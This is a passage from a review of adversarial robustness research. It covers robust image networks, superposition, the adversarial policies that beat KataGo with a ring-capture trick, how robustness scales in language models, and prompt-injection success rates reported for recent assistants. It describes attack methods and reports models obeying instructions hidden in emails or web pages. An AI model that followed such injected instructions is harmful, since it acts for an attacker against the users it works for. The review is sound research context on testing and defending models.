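The definition of a feature also remained unsatisfactory. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that anyone can create a non-robust feature by mixing a robust one with something fragile and useless. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledged that their definition allows this, but replied that such mixtures couldn't explain the next-class result. They argued that an attack would change only the useless part, so the new network would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class.

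### Do robust networks see more as people do?

In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues found the first sign that robust networks rely more on what people can see. When they drew the gradient of the loss as a picture, it looked like noise for an ordinary network but tended to trace the edges and outlines of the object for an adversarially trained one.

To clean their data, Ilyas and colleagues altered an unrelated image until a network's internal activity closely matched its activity on the original image. The result resembled the original when they used a robust network, but still looked mostly like the unrelated image when they used an ordinary one. An ordinary network can therefore treat two pictures as nearly identical even when a person sees a dog in one and a ship in the other. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports similar reconstructions from robust networks,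 and finds that many of their individual units respond to things people can recognize.

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), by Santurkar and colleagues, used the PGD attack to generate images. They started with a rough, blurry image and used PGD to change it so that a robust network gave a chosen class a higher score, which produced a recognizable picture of that class. They used the same method to fill in missing parts of photographs and to sharpen small images. With an ordinary classifier, the method produces nothing recognizable.

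Recognizable gradients are partly a result of human preferences about which changes should matter, so these pictures don't show that a robust network understands what it sees. Ilyas and colleagues described robust training as a way for developers to impose such preferences. They also studied a simple mathematical case, in which two classes are each a cloud of points, and proved that adversarial training can turn the gradient towards the line joining the two centres. This happens because the training penalises sensitivity to small L2 changes.

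Style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting, provided a practical test. The method compares a network's internal activity on the two pictures. It had worked well with an old network called VGG and badly with the more accurate ResNets that replaced it. In the Distill discussion, Reiichiro Nakano showed that it also worked with an adversarially trained ResNet. But VGG isn't much more robust than an ordinary ResNet, so robustness didn't seem to explain why VGG had worked. Engstrom and colleagues therefore measured each layer separately, using

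$$R = \frac{\text{average of the largest change an attacker can cause in the layer's output}}{\text{average difference in that output between two random images}} .$$

A low $R$ means a robust layer. Style transfer uses mainly early layers, and VGG's early layers were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. VGG's later layers were not robust and failed when used alone, while every layer of the robust ResNet gave at least some result.

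Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and adapt it to a smaller task, such as telling apart species of birds or models of car. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman and colleagues tested whether robust networks work better for this than ordinary ones, using twelve image collections. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself but often did better after being adapted. The best amount of robustness varied with the task, so a developer would have to train several versions to benefit.

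### Can the same changes fool people?

Elsayed and colleagues (2018) ran the first experiments on people, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They flashed pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asked viewers to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. To some pictures they had added a pattern designed to fool a group of networks. Viewers made more mistakes on these pictures than on ones with the same pattern turned upside down, so extra noise alone can't account for the effect.

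In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, though neither showed one. People chose the copy altered to make a network more likely to label it "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 of its 256 levels. The bias was small, and a forced choice can reveal a preference far too weak to change what anyone would call the object.

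People can also predict a network's errors to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which viewers guessed which label a computer had given to adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of them. This doesn't show that the images fooled the viewers, because they were asked only to guess the computer's label.

The strongest effects on human perception came from adversarially trained networks. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023), Gaziv and colleagues used ordinary and adversarially trained networks to design image changes of the same limited size. Changes from the ordinary networks hardly affected people, but those from the adversarially trained networks often made people see a different category, which the researchers could choose. This is the best evidence that adversarial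 training moves a network's sensitivities closer to those of human vision, because the study tested people directly instead of judging whether a gradient looks sensible.

Robust classifiers resemble human vision only to a degree. In Reznik and colleagues' tests on difficult pictures, the classifiers agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other.

### Do networks pack in too many features?

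Ilyas and colleagues explained which patterns attackers exploit, but not how a network stores them, which is where a rival explanation starts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. They called this superposition. Each feature is a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. A 20-dimensional space has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, so if a network stores 100 features there, some must overlap.

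If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, then the value the network reads for feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because few features are active in any one image. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.05 adds $100\times0.05\times0.1=0.5$ to the first feature, which could be enough to change the answer. Tiny effects add up in the same way in a linear model.

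Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with very small networks that compressed 100 numbers into 20 units and then reconstructed them. Such a network can tolerate more overlap when most of the numbers are zero, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing the share of zeros. Across 30 networks, superposition and vulnerability rose together, with a correlation of about 0.99 under one type of attack. Adversarial training also reduced superposition.

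Real networks are harder to test because nobody knows their full list of features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe internal activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders described adversarially trained ImageNet networks more accurately than ordinary ones, as expected if features overlap less in robust networks. PGD images activated about 351 features in an ordinary network's last block of layers, compared with 126 for clean images. Both findings fit the theory, but an autoencoder's error measures superposition only indirectly. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed.

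Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further by predicting what the attacks would look like. In their artificial task, the network has to say which class has the most evidence in its favour, after compressing the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. If $W$ is the table of weights that does the compressing, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions for the correct class and the target class, the best attack within an L2 budget is

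$$\delta \propto W^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

PGD found almost exactly this attack, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where random directions score zero. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Transfer between networks also depended on how the features were arranged. Networks trained on uncorrelated data arranged them differently from one another, and only 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when strong correlations in the data forced similar arrangements.

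The predictions were less successful on photographs. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, and compared the predicted and actual side effects on other classes. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Attacks still succeeded on the networks with wider layers, so overlap between the output classes can't be the main reason they worked. Overlap in earlier layers, which the test didn't measure, might be. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

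Other results suggest that the link between robustness and superposition is less consistent. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training reduces superposition when a task is hard for the size of the network, but can increase the number of features when the task is easy. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that a formula for the best attack doesn't by itself show that superposition causes the weakness.

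Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join the two explanations. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which he called non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70. The set-up nearly guaranteed this result, because an attacker could overwhelm any weak feature. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take. The experiment shows a way the two explanations could fit together, but not that real networks drop features for the same reason.

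### Are robust networks easier to take apart?

If adversarial training removes overlap, it might help researchers work out how a network computes its answers. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters. He trained one copy further in the ordinary way and another on attacked inputs, using the same billion tokens of text for both. The attacks changed the numbers that represent each token, not the text itself.

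Both copies could still correctly complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" (the answer is "Mary") about 99% of the time. For this task, the robust copy used 26% fewer of the features that a sparse autoencoder had found. Elimadi then looked for the smallest set of internal connections, or circuit, that could reproduce the behaviour.

| Share of the behaviour to reproduce | Connections needed, ordinary copy | Connections needed, robust copy |
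|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A researcher has far less to examine in the robust copy when seeking a nearly complete account of the behaviour, but a rough account is no easier to get. The robust copy was also noticeably worse at a second task, which was to complete a range of years with a later date. The advantage is real for this small model and task, but it doesn't show that adversarial training would make a leading language model easy to understand.

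### Did any of this change how developers build vision models?

Goodfellow had also hoped that work on adversarial examples would produce better ordinary classifiers, and it did at least once. In 2019 Google researchers introduced AdvProp, which trains a network on both clean and adversarial images but keeps separate internal statistics for each. It made some of the best ImageNet networks of the time more accurate on clean images, but it didn't become a standard part of training.

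The vision models that many developers adopted next did not use adversarial training. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learns to match pictures with captions, and Meta's DINOv2 (2023) learns from large collections of unlabeled pictures. Adversarial training takes more compute and lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and most customers would notice the lower accuracy long before they noticed an attack.

Robust networks have been more useful to scientists than to product developers. Gaziv and colleagues used them to steer human perception, and interpretability researchers can compare them with ordinary networks to see what changes when fragile patterns stop being useful. The relabelling experiment has also remained useful to researchers, because it is a repeatable way to show that a network can classify new photographs correctly while relying on something no person would have thought to look for.

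## Did more capable models become robust on their own?

The argument that capable models would become robust on their own is that adversarial examples are mistakes, and better models make fewer mistakes. As models improve, adversarial examples should therefore become rare and eventually stop mattering, whether or not anyone works on them.

A model can make fewer mistakes and still be vulnerable, because developers count mistakes on ordinary inputs, while an attacker searches for mistakes and needs only one. Gilmer and colleagues used their two-spheres example to show that even a model with a very low error rate can have a mistake close to most inputs.

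A better version of the argument is that if more powerful systems come to rely on the same concepts as people, as Shah predicted, they might fail only where people fail. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* takes this idea seriously but argues against relying on it. Perhaps the systems of the time offered only "a facsimile of intelligence", and truly intelligent ones would lose most of these weaknesses. A good test would be to attack a system already much better than people at its task, and by 2022 such systems existed for board games.

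### A superhuman Go program that loses to a bad player

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

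The team chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Go is always played against an opponent trying to win, so a program that plays well on average should also play well in the worst case. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, which should have exposed any weakness that was easy to find, and its search could catch errors in the network's initial evaluations. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player, and had no equivalent of invisible noise. As far as the team knew, none of the enthusiasts and professionals who had used KataGo since 2019 had exploited the weaknesses the team found.

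The adversary had two advantages. It could run KataGo's network on any position, though it couldn't see the weights, and it played against a frozen copy that didn't learn from its losses. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. As it improved, the team gave it stronger opponents, first later versions of KataGo and then versions with more search.

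The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing while behind under the scoring rules, then passed too, which ended the game. The team fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass when that could affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired program with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, exploited a more serious weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often didn't detect the danger until one move before the capture.

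| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but no practical amount made it safe from attack. It is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, and at 10 million visits a single move takes more than an hour on expensive consumer hardware.

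The adversary itself plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack by studying its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose. The adversary also won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

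A program can be far better than every human at a task and still lose in a way that a beginner could learn to avoid. This refutes the simple argument that capability brings robustness. It doesn't show that every capable system has such a weakness, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. One possible reason is that a program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots.

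### Could anyone repair the Go programs?

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary gradually stopped winning. Wang's team then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computation as the first time, and it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

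*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on attack positions, which had continued and expanded. The second was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which an adversary searched for a new attack and KataGo was then trained to resist it. The third was replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that the old type evaluated groups of stones too locally to handle a large ring.

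| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, to December 2023 | Forces a bad gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

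Each defence failed against a newly trained adversary, and the attacks took little computation. The attack that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the computation spent on the program it beat. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries but not a new one that used a slightly different ring. The new rings are no harder for a human player to deal with than the old ones.

Tseng's team trained the first professional-level Go program built on a transformer, and it lost to the same type of attack, so the older network design wasn't the cause. They think the most likely remaining cause is training by self-play.

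The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They suggested that a Go program might become fully robust if researchers could produce attacks with little enough computation to train on a very large variety of them. Researchers who use adversarial training for images have the same hope, but progress there has been slow even though the attacker's options are easier to describe.

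### Do larger language models resist attacks better?

Unlike Go programs, which are very good at one thing, language models can do many things, so they offer a test of whether broader abilities make a model more robust. FAR.AI, whose researchers had worked on both Go studies, first examined the effect of model size. Its early results, described in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, showed that larger models tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak. Chance differences in training could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes even that of a tenfold increase.

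The full study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), tested ten Pythia models with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters and more modern Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks required the model to choose between two answers, such as whether an email was spam. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly beforehand, so that ordinary errors wouldn't look like a lack of robustness.

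Size improved robustness most when models classified film reviews as positive or negative. The attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when models judged which of two words was longer. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging whether a response was harmless, but not on spam, and not clearly on judging helpfulness.

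Larger models were consistently more robust on one task, refusing harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think this is because the Qwen2.5 models in that test had already had safety training. Their experiments with adversarial training support this explanation. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness. Larger models were also more robust when the test attack differed slightly from the training attack, but no model was reliably robust when it differed a lot.

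Larger models therefore seem to gain robustness faster when they are trained for it. They also take more computation to train, so the smaller models reached the same robustness with less computation. For a model of any given size, the attacker had the advantage, because if the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep up by using less than twice as much as before. That advantage shrank as models grew. If the trend continued far enough, attacking a very large, adversarially trained model would take more computation than defending it, but no model in the study was near that point.

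Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about the company's own products in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. They found that models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, because they also followed the attacker's instructions. A weak model can be safe because it is unable to carry out the malicious instruction, and it may lose that protection as it improves.

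In "Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections", adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack with no noticeable loss of ability elsewhere, whereas robust image classifiers usually lose accuracy. The paper still recommends several layers of protection around the model, because adversarial training alone isn't enough when nobody can list every possible attack.

### Does longer reasoning help?

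The best evidence for the argument from capability came from OpenAI in January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of longer reasoning on two early models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and on a version of o1 that could process images. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and didn't tell the models what kind of attack to expect. Longer reasoning also makes the models better at ordinary work, so this was a fairly direct test of whether general ability brings robustness.

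| Task | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic and harder mathematics problems | Attacks usually succeeded less often, with rates falling towards zero |
| Following clear rules | Attacks succeeded less often |
| Answering questions from a web page with malicious instructions | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Classifying adversarial images | Accuracy generally rose, as it did on clean images |
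| Refusing harmful requests, against a standard set of attacks | Resistance rose almost steadily |
| Refusing harmful requests, against an attacker that adapted | Little sign of improvement |

On some of the mathematics tasks, attacks at first succeeded more often as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers think that a model with very little time to reason couldn't work out what the attacker wanted, the same accidental protection that Google DeepMind described.

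OpenAI also had forty people try to make o1-preview break its rules, without telling them how long the model would reason. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest. The three settings in between barely differed, at 15.6 to 16.8. Doubling the number of attempts is an improvement, but a determined attacker would still be willing to make 23.

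Zaremba and colleagues argue that the failure on harmful requests wasn't really a failure of robustness. Many such requests concern information with both innocent and harmful uses, and the automatic grader sometimes counted an answer as a violation when OpenAI's policy allowed it. That is plausible, and it shows how much harder robustness is to define for a chatbot than for a classifier with ten labels. But ambiguous requests are common in real use, so a method that helps mainly when the rules are clear leaves much of what developers worry about unsolved. The team also found an attack that made o1-mini more vulnerable by getting it to reason less, though o1-preview resisted it much better.

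### How well do the models of 2026 resist?

Adaptive attacks have defeated many language-model defences, so developers' robustness figures, like image classifiers' accuracy scores under attack, are only as reliable as the attacks used to measure them. With that caveat, developers' recent figures for prompt injection show a large improvement.

The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 against strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. Competing models had rates as high as 92%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others.

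Results for its successor, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, depended heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. The model's general ability was the same in both settings, so it can't alone explain how robust the model was.

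By July the figures were much lower. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and web browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that in a Gray Swan test the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate was 2.8% for Fable 5 and 2.6% for Mythos 5, two versions of another Anthropic model with different safeguards.

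The 2.0% shouldn't be compared with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5, because the two tests may have used different attacks. The browser result is impressive, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, seeing none succeed would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers also reuse whatever works. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

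The next model, Claude Opus 5.5, was more capable again, and its robustness results were mixed. It did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September. But Anthropic warned that it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

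These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from general ability and how much from work on this problem. The improvement was fast, and Anthropic was measuring and reporting injection rates for each new model, which suggests that deliberate work mattered. Google DeepMind had trained Gemini against such attacks. If the capability argument is right, models should improve even without that effort, but no developer has published a comparison that would test this on a current model.

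For misuse, where the user is the attacker, Anthropic relies partly on separate filters. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, and that strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology allow Anthropic to offer Fable to everyone. Later that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

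The pause doesn't necessarily mean that attackers were getting through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no critical jailbreak (a way of getting a model to break its rules) for Fable 5.1, and reports that the company was working both to make the filters more robust and to stop them blocking harmless requests. Either problem could justify a delay. But if models became safe against misuse simply by becoming more capable, their developer would have little need for such filters and no reason to delay a release because of them.

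### What were the odds of a solution?

In March 2023, FAR.AI gave subjective probabilities for when the robustness problem would be solved: 20% before transformative AI, 45% afterwards and 35% never. By transformative AI, it meant AI on which a large share of the world economy would come to depend.

"Solved" deliberately set a modest standard. It meant that nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A system would pass even if attackers could sometimes cheat it out of a little money, or if they could divert it for a while but did no lasting harm and eventually ran out of tricks. This standard doesn't require perfect scores on CIFAR-10 or a chatbot that never breaks a rule.

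The 20% estimate was based on the chance of a sudden insight or of steady progress alongside capability. FAR.AI thought a later solution was more likely because much more money would depend on vulnerable systems by then, and AI could do some of the research. It compared this with cryptography, where codebreakers broke one cipher after another for decades before designers produced ciphers that have withstood determined attack since 2001. The case for "never" was that advances in machine learning help attackers as well as defenders. People also remain vulnerable to manipulation despite having evolved among manipulators, and some give everything they own to a cult.

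Some of the evidence since then counts against an early solution. All three Go defences failed in 2024, in a setting that should have favoured them, and the CIFAR-10 record has risen only a few points since 2023. The fall in prompt injection rates is evidence for an early solution, and is the kind of steady progress that FAR.AI thought might be enough. FAR.AI also expected a solution later partly because companies would gain a commercial reason to protect their systems. That has partly happened early, since companies already sell agents that attackers want to exploit.

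20% still looks reasonable, and perhaps slightly low. The improvement on prompt injection is recent, has been reported largely by one company, and concerns attacks that testers already knew how to make. A low average rate is also little evidence of whether models meet FAR.AI's standard, which depends on whether a well-funded attacker could cause a catastrophe with the few attacks that still work. The other two estimates can't be checked yet. In September 2026, Anthropic still judged Opus 5.5 far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

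## Did adversarial examples become a real security threat?

In 2017, OpenAI illustrated the danger with a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign. Researchers have since shown many times that they can fool models, but it is less clear that anyone else has a reason to, or would do it by making faint changes to an image.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most defence papers assumed the wrong kind of attacker. They found well over fifty recent papers in which the attacker gets a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small limit. They then listed other constraints an attacker might face and looked for a realistic example of each.

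| What constrains the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| The altered input must look identical to the original | They found no convincing one |
| The content must survive, but changes can be obvious | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must not make a bystander suspicious | Getting a banned person past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| The input must deliver something | Spam with an advert in it, or malware that still runs |
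| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Attackers may prefer a subtle change because it can take longer to discover, but if it fails, they can try a cruder one. People watching a pirated boxing match, for example, want the attack to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture.

The stop sign example doesn't fit the small-change rules well. Someone who wants cars to drive through a junction can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues found similar problems with other popular examples. Glasses that fool a face-recognition system don't fool the guard standing next to it, so an intruder would be better off with a good disguise. A forger who alters a cheque so that a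 machine misreads the amount will lose the money once a bank teller looks at the cheque.

An attacker can also submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defences lower clean accuracy, so they make this easier.

To show how few attacks a small perturbation budget covers, Gilmer's team attacked the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its own L-infinity budget. They drew a straight line across each digit at a random angle, leaving the digit readable. Half the time, the network made a mistake within six tries. When they instead changed only the background pixels, its accuracy fell to zero.

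### The case for studying small changes

Goodfellow co-authored this critique, but the paper includes his disagreement with part of it. He argued that the number of mistakes a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models. By that standard, the one-step gradient attack exposes a serious weakness, because a single calculation produces a mistake with high probability on most undefended models. He also defended studying small changes as basic research that might help security later.

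The other argument was that small changes are easy to score automatically. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended them as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues thought by 2018 that this hadn't happened, because the best defences didn't seem to work against other attacks. That was a little too harsh. The largest adversarially trained ImageNet network later resisted L1 and L2 attacks it hadn't trained on, though these attacks are also defined by limits on pixel changes.

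Both sides had a point. Small changes to inputs were useful for comparing defences and studying networks, but they poorly reflected how real attackers behave, and many papers used the stop sign example to suggest otherwise.

### What do real attackers do?

At a July 2022 seminar on machine learning security, several people from industry said that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) set out to check this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

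"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no case caused by gradient-based adversarial examples. It then examined data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites, which are fake pages that steal passwords. In one month the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at some of the others and found tricks that had been around for decades.

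This is useful evidence because it comes from a working product, but the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A page that fooled it completely would have passed as harmless and never reached an expert. Incident databases have a similar weakness, since a victim who never notices an attack can't report it. Apruzzese and colleagues were careful about this in their conference talk, saying "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

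They also explained why attackers might not bother with adversarial examples. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, which mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block anyone who sends large numbers of test messages, and the filter doesn't respond instantly, so spammers get little feedback. Fooling one network also achieves nothing if another layer catches the message.

Relying on skill can also take fewer resources than relying on computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Academic work mostly ignored the resources an attack requires. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars, and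 none measured human effort.

Four years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still described gradient attacks as impractical against systems that watch networks for intruders, because outsiders can't see the model's weights and the systems aren't built to answer their queries. The paper also states that there is no concrete evidence of such an attack, but it cites Apruzzese's team for this rather than reporting a new finding.

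Attackers could also reach the same result without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could try random changes to a file and keep the ones that help it evade detection. The resulting file would still be an adversarial example.

In this wider sense, attacks on classifiers are common and much older than the 2013 papers. Spammers misspelled words that filters looked for, and later put their adverts into images. Malware authors wrote viruses that encrypt and rearrange their own code. Film pirates hid whole movies inside 360-degree videos to get them past YouTube's copyright checks. The evidence on face recognition is thinner, because the cases that Gilmer and colleagues cite, such as the glasses and a successful attack on the iPhone's face lock, are demonstrations rather than crimes.

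### Do the attacks work on real cars?

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, with consistent results in real driving. That study covered only one product. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading US brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, and presented the results at a security conference in 2025.

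Wang's team chose the three published attacks that seemed most likely to work, all of which use printed stickers to make a camera miss a sign. None of the original teams had released code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from those teams. They designed the stickers against two publicly available detection models, without access to the cars' software, and tried them on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Because not every car recognizes both signs, they had 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model to test, and they ran each one three times.

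In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognized the sign every time. The attack succeeded every time in the other two, both of which hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested their attacks on models they hadn't been designed against. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, had once fooled a commercial car, but it failed against all four cars in this test.

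Wang and colleagues think one reason is that many cars remember signs. Three of the four kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and forgot it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera might detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments, and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each. It hides the sign throughout only

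$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

of the time. With a 50% chance at each moment, the figure is about 0.1%. A fake sign has the opposite advantage, because the car has to be fooled only once. With a 10% chance at each of ten moments, a fake sign would succeed about 65% of the time.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the stickers fooled has it. The tests were also limited to driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunny weather, and the team didn't test fake signs on the cars. They also didn't design attacks for a particular car, as a determined attacker would. One of the two successful attacks had transferred less than 20% of the time in its original paper, so published success rates could underestimate as well as overestimate how well an attack would work on these cars.

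The results also weaken an argument for studying small changes. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a model that isn't robust to small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks. Ordinary detection models aren't robust to small changes, yet most of these cars withstood realistic attacks by an outsider. The argument still holds when the attacker has the car's software and plenty of time.

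### Why hidden instructions became the pressing problem

Attackers had little to gain from making a classifier mislabel a photograph, but they have more to gain from controlling an AI agent that reads email, browses the web and can spend money or run programs. They can try to do this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in what the agent reads.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why prompt injection is hard to fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. For decades, attackers have used SQL injection to break into websites by typing database commands into ordinary forms. Developers largely solved that problem by telling the database which part of a request is a command and which is only data. A language model has no such separation. It predicts what comes next from a single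 stream of text, so an instruction in a job applicant's CV can influence it just as the recruiter's instructions do.

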